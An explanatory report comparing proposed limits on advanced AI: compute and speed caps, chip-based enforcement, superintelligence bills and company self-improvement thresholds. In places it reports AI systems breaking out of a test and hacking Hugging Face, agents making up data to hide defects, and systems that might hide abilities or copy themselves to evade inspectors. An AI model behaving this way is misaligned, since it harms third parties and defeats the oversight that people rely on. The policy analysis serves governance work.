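Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (Keep the Future Human, 2025) proposes two caps. Governments would forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 total FLOP to produce, and any system that ran at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report even models far below those levels. Aguirre also wants strict liability for highly capable, general and autonomous systems, meaning that their makers would pay for harm even if nobody had been careless. Systems could escape that liability by staying at or below a tenth of both caps.

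| Rule | Total computation | Rate of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting begins | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Highest level for exemption from strict liability | 10^26 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Prohibition begins | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

Aguirre says the reporting rate is equivalent to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s. The cap on running speed would therefore correspond to about 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. The tenfold difference between the chips may partly reflect the precision of the arithmetic. Chips perform more operations a second when each number has fewer digits, and Aguirre's earlier essay recommends counting operations on 16-bit numbers as the standard. If a law didn't specify the precision, companies would have an incentive to choose whichever gave the lower count.

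Aguirre would place systems above either cap in the highest of five risk tiers and prohibit them until governments agreed internationally to raise the cap. The lower tiers depend partly on whether a system matches human experts.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the quantities. For any output of an AI model, Aguirre would trace back every computation that could have changed it, including training, data preparation and the work of other AI models whose outputs went into it. The sum is the "Output Compute". The rate follows from it:

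Inference Compute Rate = computation used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs

A system that gives an answer every 10 seconds and uses 10^16 FLOP for each one runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. For a single model running steadily, Aguirre approximates this rate by the total speed of the computers it runs on.

Unlike the EU's rules, Aguirre's method counts the training of a teacher model towards the total for a distilled student. It does not count models that people trained and then discarded based on their own judgment.

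Taken literally, the definitions also limit how long a system can work on its own, because the computation adds up when each output builds on earlier ones. A system running at the maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s would use the full allowance of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If its training had already used half the allowance, it would have 58 days. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the remaining half would last 16 years, so the restriction would matter only for very large systems. Aguirre stops tracing computation back where a human has significantly changed the input, so a person who took a real part in the work could restart the count for everything except training.

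The definition is less clear about a data centre that serves many customers. If a million people hold separate conversations with the same model, no conversation affects the others, and each answer takes little computation. Aguirre's approximation would still count the whole cluster. Depending on the interpretation, a company could be far over the cap or far under it, so a law would need to specify which computations belong to one system.

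### The cap in human terms

Expressing 10^20 FLOP/s as a number of people requires an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways to estimate this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One is to count the signals that pass between neurons and estimate how many operations a computer would need to reproduce their effect, which gives roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he did the research for, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain can do. This assumes the right software, which nobody knows how to write.

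At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, Aguirre's cap would allow the equivalent of 100,000 brains. Carlsmith's range of estimates gives between 1,000 and 10 million. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* reports that the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers puts the brain at 10^21 FLOP/s and considers that an underestimate. At that figure, the cap would allow only a tenth of a brain.

Existing language models give another conversion. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are called active parameters. A model with 10^11 of them needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a system at the cap could produce

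10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8 tokens per second

A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second. The system would therefore put out as much text as 150 million people talking at once.

| What counts as one human | FLOP/s for one human | Humans allowed by the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A brain, Dettmers's estimate | 10^21 | 0.1 |
| A brain, top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 1,000 |
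| A brain, Carlsmith's preferred figure | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| A brain, bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 10 million |
| A speaker, matched by a model with 10^11 active parameters | 6.7 × 10^11 | 150 million |

The last figure measures the number of words, not their quality. Even so, the estimates differ by a factor of more than a billion, so it is hard to claim that the cap is equivalent to any particular number of people. In every row except the first, the cap allows a very large workforce.

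The table also doesn't show how fast each member of that workforce thinks. By Carlsmith's preferred figure, 10^20 FLOP/s could run 100,000 minds at human speed or, if the hardware permitted it, one mind at 100,000 times human speed, which would do a year's thinking in about five minutes. The cap applies equally to both cases, although the argument for a speed limit is mostly about the second.

An earlier version of Aguirre's proposal was much closer to a limit relative to human speed. The 2024 revision of his essay used an example cap of 10^16 FLOP/s, the top of the range he thought sufficient for an AI to process text at human speed. He based this estimate partly on a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token for OpenAI's GPT-4. If human thought runs at 7 tokens a second, matching it would take GPT-4 about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the cap would have let a similar model run at about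 two and a half times human pace.

But the leaked figure looks wrong, because at two operations per parameter, 560 trillion operations per token would require 280 trillion active parameters. If the true number was 560 *billion* operations, matching human pace would take about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap, which Aguirre chose with human speed in mind, would have allowed about 2,500 times that. Aguirre also cites a leaked estimate that GPT-4 needed 128 A100 chips to run fast enough, but a cluster of that size can serve many users at once, so its total speed is a poor guide to the speed of any one conversation.

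The 2025 proposal raised the cap on running speed by a factor of 10,000, from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, but raised the cap on total computation only tenfold. The old speed limit, equivalent to about ten H100 chips, would have affected ordinary commercial use. The new one would not affect most such use, but it is no longer tied to the speed of a person.

### How fast one copy runs

Estimates of serial speed vary because people measure different things. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* says existing agents generally act one step at a time "at approximately human pace and scale", and warns that this may not last. Aguirre says current systems produce output at ten times human speed. These estimates can both be right, because a model may write a command much faster than a person could type it, then wait for a program that takes as long to run as it would for a person.

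Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated in 2023 that a leading model of 2030 would process words about five times as fast as a person. He thought its owner could raise that to 125 times human speed by paying five times as much for each operation. If a person processes 7 tokens a second, the faster model would process 875. At that speed, a single copy of a model with 10^11 active parameters would use about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is less than a five-hundred-thousandth of Aguirre's cap and far below the reporting threshold.

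The human pace is also uncertain. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, carries only about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in vastly more. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 10 bits a second is close to the output of a very fast typist.

Whether a system is legal could depend on which of these baselines the law uses. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, or about 200 letters. That is 15 times as fast as a person speaks, about 7 times as fast as Aguirre estimates people think, and 20 times the human information rate that Zheng and Meister found. Under a limit of ten times human speed, the model would be legal only on Aguirre's measure. A direct limit in tokens per second would avoid this dispute, as the message rate does in finance, but lawmakers would still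 need a reason for the number they chose.

### Building the limit into chips

Aguirre wants the hardware to enforce his rules. AI chips can hold a secret cryptographic key, which lets them prove their identity and check whether they have permission to run. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, would grant this permission remotely. Clusters capable of more than 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission and would have to send the governor usage data. He thinks existing chips have the features for a first version, though a robust one would require changes to later generations.

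One way to impose a speed limit is to give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. If every chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s and no group can contain more than 100,000 chips, no group can exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. The governor does not need access to the model or its data. Alternatively, the governor could license a fixed amount of computation at a time, and the system would stop when that ran out. Licensing by the hour or the day would limit the average rate, but a system could still use up its allowance in a burst.

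Connection lists suit training better than everyday use. Training a large model requires very fast links between chips, so limiting these links limits the size of the training run. But copies of a finished model can cooperate by exchanging text over an ordinary internet connection. Aguirre's definition would count two clusters as contributing to the same output if the work of one affected the other, but a chip cannot detect whether the text it receives came from a person or another AI.

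None of these mechanisms directly controls how fast one copy thinks. In a footnote to the 2024 revision, Aguirre mentions one that could, a law requiring a minimum time between successive computations in an AI system once the computation behind them passed a threshold. He doesn't specify the minimum. If it were a seventh of a second per token, no copy could write faster than his estimate of human thought. The effect would depend on what counts as one computation. A model passes each token through many layers of calculation, so a pause that long after every layer would slow it far more than a pause after every token.

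Aguirre admits that limits on computation would weaken with time. As chips got faster, the rules would cover smaller clusters and perhaps eventually single chips. Better algorithms would achieve more with the same number of operations. He cites a study that found the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models followed the same trend, 10^20 FLOP/s would do after five years what almost 10^22 does now. His proposed international agency could lower the cap in response, but he accepts that a limit on computation might not stay useful for long. A minimum interval between tokens would not need adjusting for faster chips, although each token could become more valuable.

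### More copies, or fewer steps

A limit on serial speed would still let a company run more copies. If each copy of a model with 10^11 active parameters wrote 7 tokens a second, Aguirre's cap on total computation per second would permit about 70 million of them. Without that cap, the number of copies would be limited only by the number of chips. The speed limit would slow any single long chain of reasoning, but it would do little for the reviewer, who would face a large volume of results from slow copies instead of fast ones.

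The cap on FLOP/s would not stop a company from running one copy very fast. The two limits could complement each other, because the speed limit restrains each chain of steps and the FLOP/s cap restrains the total amount of work. But a company could spread copies over several clusters, each below the cap, and regulators would then have to show that the clusters were working together. Aguirre thinks that many highly capable systems running in parallel, at high speed and in close communication, would probably amount to superintelligence.

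A company could also get more out of each step by training the system better, using a larger model, or having the model consider more alternatives before choosing each token. A limit on tokens per second restricts none of these. If a system needs only a quarter of the steps that an expert takes for an 8-hour task, and the law holds it to the expert's pace per step, it would still finish in two hours. METR found that agents save much of their time by taking fewer actions, which suggests that they already gain some of their advantage this way, without anyone trying to evade a limit.

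Lawmakers could instead limit the time per task, so that a system could not deliver the 8-hour task in less than, say, 48 minutes, a tenth of the human time. They would then need to know how long a person takes on every kind of task, and no such time exists for work that no person can do. A company's system could also finish the task in 20 minutes and start its next one while the company held the result back for another 28. If the purpose is to let someone examine an action before it takes effect, holding the result back would be good compliance, provided that the reviewer can see it during those 28 minutes.

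## Rules triggered by matching or exceeding human performance

An AI system limited to human speed could still do better work than any person. Several bills and campaigns therefore compare AI with people by ability rather than speed. They use words such as "match", "exceed" and "most", which a regulator or court would have to interpret. None of them sets a numerical threshold, such as twice or ten times human performance.

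### Definitions in bills and campaigns

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strictest American bill of this kind on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, came out before the text of the bill. It defined superintelligence as either a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

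The wording had changed by the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. In their announcement, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the first test is whether an AI "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This drops "match" and replaces "a broad range" with "most domains". The announcement doesn't mention easy modification, but it is a summary, so the bill may still include that clause.

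Dropping "match" changed which systems the bill covered. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* explains that, in common usage, an AGI matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence surpasses even the most capable people. The first version of the bill would therefore have banned AGI, although its title referred to superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the first wording, a prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence against OpenAI.

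The bill also uses training compute, but to decide which work must pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would have to stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The permanent ban on superintelligence depends on a system's ability, so it could cover a distilled model trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

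The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a narrow bill might not need to define superintelligence.

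Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already used the phrases "match or exceed" and "can easily be modified" in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Their definition of superintelligence has three parts, which Legisletter's *S. 2938* paraphrases as operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control. A system meets the definition if it has all three characteristics or can easily be modified to have them. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a system only has to exceed people, and self-modification is listed separately as a warning sign.

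The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would look for superintelligence among other things. Developers who deployed a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't forbid superintelligence. Its stated purpose, in the text on Congress.wiki, is to give Congress data on which to base later regulation. The bill uses compute to decide who must submit to testing and comparison with humans to decide what to test for. This is sensible, though like any compute filter it misses capable models below the threshold.

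The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, a petition from October 2025, uses a far higher threshold. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public buy-in, conditions quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another American bill. A petition can leave the details to others, but a court would have trouble applying "essentially all" as a legal test.

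Campaigners who have drafted rules tend to use something easier to check than a comparison with human performance. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil, proposes a treaty whose main provision is a ban on developing systems above an agreed amount of computation. ControlAI's later plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. One of its goals is to keep AI below superhuman level at general tasks, but it would do this through licensing and specific bans, such as bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems and on systems that can break out of the environment in which they run.

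| Text | Comparison | Breadth | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Match or exceed humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | Ban |
| Sanders–Casar announcement, 23 September 2026 | Exceed humans | Most domains | Ban |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Match or exceed humans, with autonomy and possible self-modification | Most domains | Subject of federal testing |
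| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Ban until both conditions hold |

### Graded rules instead of a ban

Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems into five risk tiers based on their autonomy, generality and intelligence, rather than drawing a single line between permitted and forbidden ability. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or could easily be made to. It is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses and can learn tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks.

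| Tier | System | Needed before training | Needed before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk is bounded, and controls such as an off switch nobody can remove |
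| 4 | Above either of Aguirre's caps on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre gives AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that is strong in intelligence but not in generality. AlphaFold does something no biologist can do, yet it would probably fall in tier 1 and face few obligations, which seems right because it does nothing else.

The tiers use the same vague terms as the American bills, including "easily" and "broad range", but a mistake has milder consequences. If an official wrongly decides that a system matches experts, the developer has to register it or pay for an audit. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the same mistake could put someone in prison. Aguirre's outright prohibition depends on computation, not on comparison with humans.

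The EU AI Act also uses the phrase "match or exceed", but it compares a model with the most advanced AI models instead of with people. This baseline rises as the best models improve, so a model could stop meeting the definition without changing. A human baseline would stay roughly the same.

Annex XIII of the Act explains how the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the training compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider:

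- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training, or stand-ins such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
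- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex sets no minimum score and assigns no weights to its criteria. It doesn't mention human performance, although many benchmarks report a human result and nothing prevents the Commission from using those results. A distilled model with strong test results and wide access to tools could qualify even if its training took a small fraction of 10^25 FLOP. Once the model was designated, its provider would have the same duties as the provider of a model above the threshold, and could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

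Annex XIII lets the Commission judge capability from mixed evidence without a formula. This works because the duties apply after the Commission has decided. A criminal ban, by contrast, must let developers work out for themselves beforehand whether they would break it.

### A system that is brilliant at mathematics

Current AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. Outlook India reports that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude, while attempting the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined the result, which hardly anyone alive could have produced. The same article cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which notes that current systems still generate false information and make basic errors in projects with many steps.

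A system might beat nearly everyone at mathematics but be unable to reliably organise a conference or keep a company's accounts for a month. It would fall outside the Statement on Superintelligence, since it fails at things many people do every day. It would probably fall outside the Hawley–Blumenthal definition too, because it doesn't work effectively on its own for long periods. Whether it exceeds humans "across most domains", as the Sanders–Casar bill requires, depends on who lists the domains.

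Suppose an expert witness divides human cognition into 12 domains and finds that the system exceeds people in seven of them, including algebra, geometry, statistics and logic. That is most of the domains, so the system is illegal. A defence witness doesn't dispute the test results but counts those four subjects as one domain, mathematics. The system now exceeds people in four domains out of nine, so it is legal.

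Legislators could prevent this by putting the list in the law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* covers one possible model, a definition of AGI that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. They divide cognition into ten domains, each worth ten points, and use a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

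Even with an agreed list of domains, the result depends on the rule for counting them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, fully matched the adult in two of the ten domains, which few people would call a broad range. It earned more than half the points in five domains, one short of "most". Newer models have probably gained points, but lawmakers would face the same choice of rule with any set of scores. Equal weights are also debatable, because a law meant to prevent loss of control might reasonably give more weight to planning than to hearing.

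A worse problem with counting domains is that a company could keep its system legal by leaving it poor at enough harmless things. A model that exceeded every human at hacking, persuasion and AI research could stay below "most domains" if its maker never trained it to understand music, recognise faces or write fiction. Breadth makes an AI system more like a person, but a system doesn't need to be broad to be dangerous. The second half of the Sanders–Casar definition, which covers the ability to destroy or disempower humanity and doesn't depend on human performance, presumably exists to catch such a system.

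### "Match" and "exceed"

A rule that uses the word "match" needs a margin, because two results are almost never identical. The best model in the GDPval study equalled or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. That falls short if parity means 50%, but it would count as a match if a court allowed five points either way for measurement error. "Exceed" needs no such margin, but without a minimum lead it covers a system that is only marginally better than humans. The Statement on Superintelligence adds "significantly", which would also need to be defined.

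An average score can hide serious failures. A system that does 99 bookkeeping tasks slightly better than an accountant but fabricates an invoice on the hundredth might have the higher average, but no employer would consider it a match for the accountant. A company under investigation for building a superintelligence would emphasise the fabricated invoice, because its system's unreliability would be its best defence. A ban should not excuse a very capable system for being erratic, because erratic behaviour makes such a system more dangerous.

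A court would also have to decide which humans to compare the system with. A system can outperform a typical adult but do worse than a typical professional and far worse than the best specialist. "Human cognitive performance" could refer to any of the three, and the choice can matter more than everything else in the definition.

### "Can easily be modified"

The modification clause prevents a developer from training a system to superhuman level, disabling some of its abilities before a test, and restoring them afterwards. But it also makes legality depend on a version of the system that may not exist, so the court has to decide what someone could turn the system into and how hard that would be.

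American courts have faced a similar question about guns. Federal law defines a machine gun to include a weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. In 1973, in *United States v. Smith*, an appeals court held that a gun qualified even though the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. Another appeals court, in a 2006 case about an M14 rifle, considered the time, expertise, equipment, parts and cost that the restoration required. Judges could consider the same factors for an AI model. But unlike a gunsmith restoring a gun, someone retraining a model often finds out what it can do only afterwards.

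The evidence on post-training suggests that "easily" could cover a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth would cost about $700,000 on Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions, which OpenAI could easily afford but a graduate student could not. If anyone can download the model, lawmakers would have to specify whose resources count. Connecting a model to better tools costs even less and may require no training.

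Legislators could replace "easily" with a limit on resources, for example by asking whether a competent team could bring out the ability within a stated amount of computation and number of weeks. An evaluator could prove that this is possible by doing it, but a failed attempt wouldn't show that every other team would fail too. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by capping the computation that anyone may use to modify an existing model, regardless of what the modified model can do.

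### Why name the outcome at all

Rules based on human comparison have a political advantage over compute thresholds because voters can understand what the law is for, even though a number like 10^25 floating-point operations is less ambiguous. Axios quotes Sanders describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control." People can agree or disagree with banning that, whereas very few have an opinion on floating-point operations.

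A definition based on the feared outcome also stays relevant when technology changes. If a new algorithm produced superintelligence with a hundredth of the expected computation, a compute cap would miss it, but the ban would still apply. Lawmakers don't need to predict whether the danger will come from larger training runs, longer reasoning or a thousand cooperating copies. Such a ban can also leave useful AI unrestricted. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

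The public may not understand the word as well as claimed, however. Sanders's "smarter than any human" is close to the Statement on Superintelligence, but his bill requires only that a system exceed unspecified human performance in most domains. Someone could support the first description and be surprised by what the bill covers. President Trump has added to the confusion by ordering his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because "artificial" sounds fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A statute's own definition would override that usage in court, but not in public debate.

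Industry leaders are no more precise. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He gives a number, but "smarter" has no unit of measurement.

### The ban that comes too late

A ban on a type of system takes effect only after somebody has built one. Nobody can show before training that a planned model will exceed people across most domains, for the same reason that Scher and colleagues gave for settling on compute. If the finished system is as dangerous as the ban's sponsors fear, it might copy itself elsewhere or hide its abilities before an inspector arrives, and a prosecution would do little good. The clause on disempowering humanity is the extreme case, because the only conclusive proof that a system could disempower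 humanity would be that it had already done so.

Most criminal law applies after the fact, but the threat of prison still deters people. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act rely on this deterrence. The Act would punish attempts to break the ban as well as completed violations, and Reason notes that the penalties also cover reckless conduct. A developer who went ahead with a training run knowing that it might well produce superintelligence could be guilty even without wanting that result.

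A ban deters people only if they can tell when they would be breaking it. A laboratory that believes its next model will stay below human level in most domains will go ahead, and its belief may be reasonable because so little is known in advance. American courts also refuse to enforce criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court added that laws can generally apply a standard of risk to what a person actually did. A ban based only on an actual system's test results would therefore have a better chance of surviving a challenge than a clause about what the system could become.

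### Banning the steps before it

The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban AI systems with abilities that would come before superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another covers hacking into computers. Roll Call adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of the listed traits.

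Testing for these traits answers much of the objection about timing, because an evaluator can check whether a system breaks into a computer or deceives a tester while it is still far from able to overpower anyone. Most of the traits don't require a human baseline, which removes the disputes over domains and margins. A rule based on them would also cover narrow but dangerous systems that a "most domains" threshold would miss.

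The drawback is that the ban reaches systems that already exist. *Reason* points out that the sponsors' announcement describes current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both are listed traits, so by the sponsors' account the leading laboratories would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. Deception isn't rare either, since *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found agents making up data to hide defects in their work. *Reason* also objects that the bill outlaws systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is the opposite of the complaint that a ban on superintelligence comes too late. Legislators can't fully satisfy both, because a rule that acts before the harm will stop some systems that would never have caused any.

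The sponsors may not see this as a defect, because they want to stop frontier development anyway. Their plan also has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden trait. Nobody can yet do that reliably, and the modification problem would return if the trait were easy to put back.

A less drastic approach is to use a precursor as a trigger. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the bill would monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at AI research on their own. If the monitors misjudge a system, the developer does some unnecessary reporting, but no one faces prison. Monitoring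 doesn't stop anything by itself, but it would produce some of the evidence that a later ban would need.

The list of precursors still relies partly on comparisons with humans. "Greatly accelerate" raises the same difficulty as "most domains", because someone has to know how fast AI research would go without AI and decide how large an increase counts as great. The part about automating research sets no minimum either. Under a literal reading, it covers a system that automates one tedious part of an experiment, and most programmers already have such a system.

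## Limits on how much AI may speed up AI research

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems able to "greatly accelerate" AI research, but gives no figure for "greatly". OpenAI's safety policy sets a threshold at five times the research pace of 2024, and Anthropic's sets one at a doubling. These appear to be the only thresholds for advanced AI set as an explicit multiple of what people once achieved mostly by themselves.

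Pace is easier to express as a multiple than ability is, because pace is measured in time. If an advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 takes four weeks now, the multiple is five, and the company can take the baseline from its own records.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that better training methods, data and surrounding software could make AI much more capable on existing chips. Sceptics of runaway self-improvement say that progress would have to wait for faster chips. If it did not have to wait, supervisors would have less and less time to understand each new system before the next one arrived.

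### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches one of them, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stated security standard.

A model reaches the Critical level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It also does so if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks. At this level the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

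OpenAI has not announced that a model has crossed this line, but the framework imposes the same duty to halt for Critical abilities in cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the threshold. It released Astra 16 days later. The duty to halt ends once OpenAI decides that it has specified good enough safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was also revising the framework.

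Anthropic's threshold is a lasting doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI itself. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* expressed the doubling in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Effective compute would have to grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that it grew 35-fold in an average year, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. If the threshold was crossed, Anthropic had to strengthen its protection against theft of the model.

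Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now relies more on published risk reports, and the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A threshold of two is stricter than a threshold of five only if the consequences of crossing them are comparable.

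Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI. It gives no number for "substantially", so it is unclear whether a factor of 1.5 would count. The main duty at this threshold is tighter security.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the condition, plus any progress it made while accelerating to that speed. At double the 2024 pace, six months would bring only a year's progress. The critique also points out that OpenAI never defines "generational improvement" and certifies the result itself. The safety report for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for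 self-improvement. Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection.

The critique suggests instead halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would measure this. The promise would be clearer, but 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that METR's tests have run out of sufficiently hard tasks. A time horizon also measures a system's abilities, so it would show a change in the pace of research only indirectly.

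No law sets any of these multiples. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and that document overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, but neither legislature chose the multiple of five.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier is the clearest measure of what these thresholds are meant to capture. In Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional but detailed forecast, an AI company reaches a multiplier of 10 after automating most of its research, so ten weeks' worth of progress takes one week.

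A company doesn't get that far just by having AI that works ten times faster than its staff, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If AI did 80% of a research project 50 times faster, the multiplier would be

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 4.6

The project would fall short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold despite the AI's fiftyfold speed. Even if the AI took no time, the other 20% of the work would limit the multiplier to exactly 5.

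The same formula gives the share of the work that AI would have to speed up to reach a chosen threshold. If f is that share, M the multiplier and S the speed multiple on the affected tasks, then

f = (1 − 1 ÷ M) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ S)

| Progress multiplier | Share of work needed if AI is 50 times faster | Share needed if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 82% | 80% |
| 10 | 92% | 90% |

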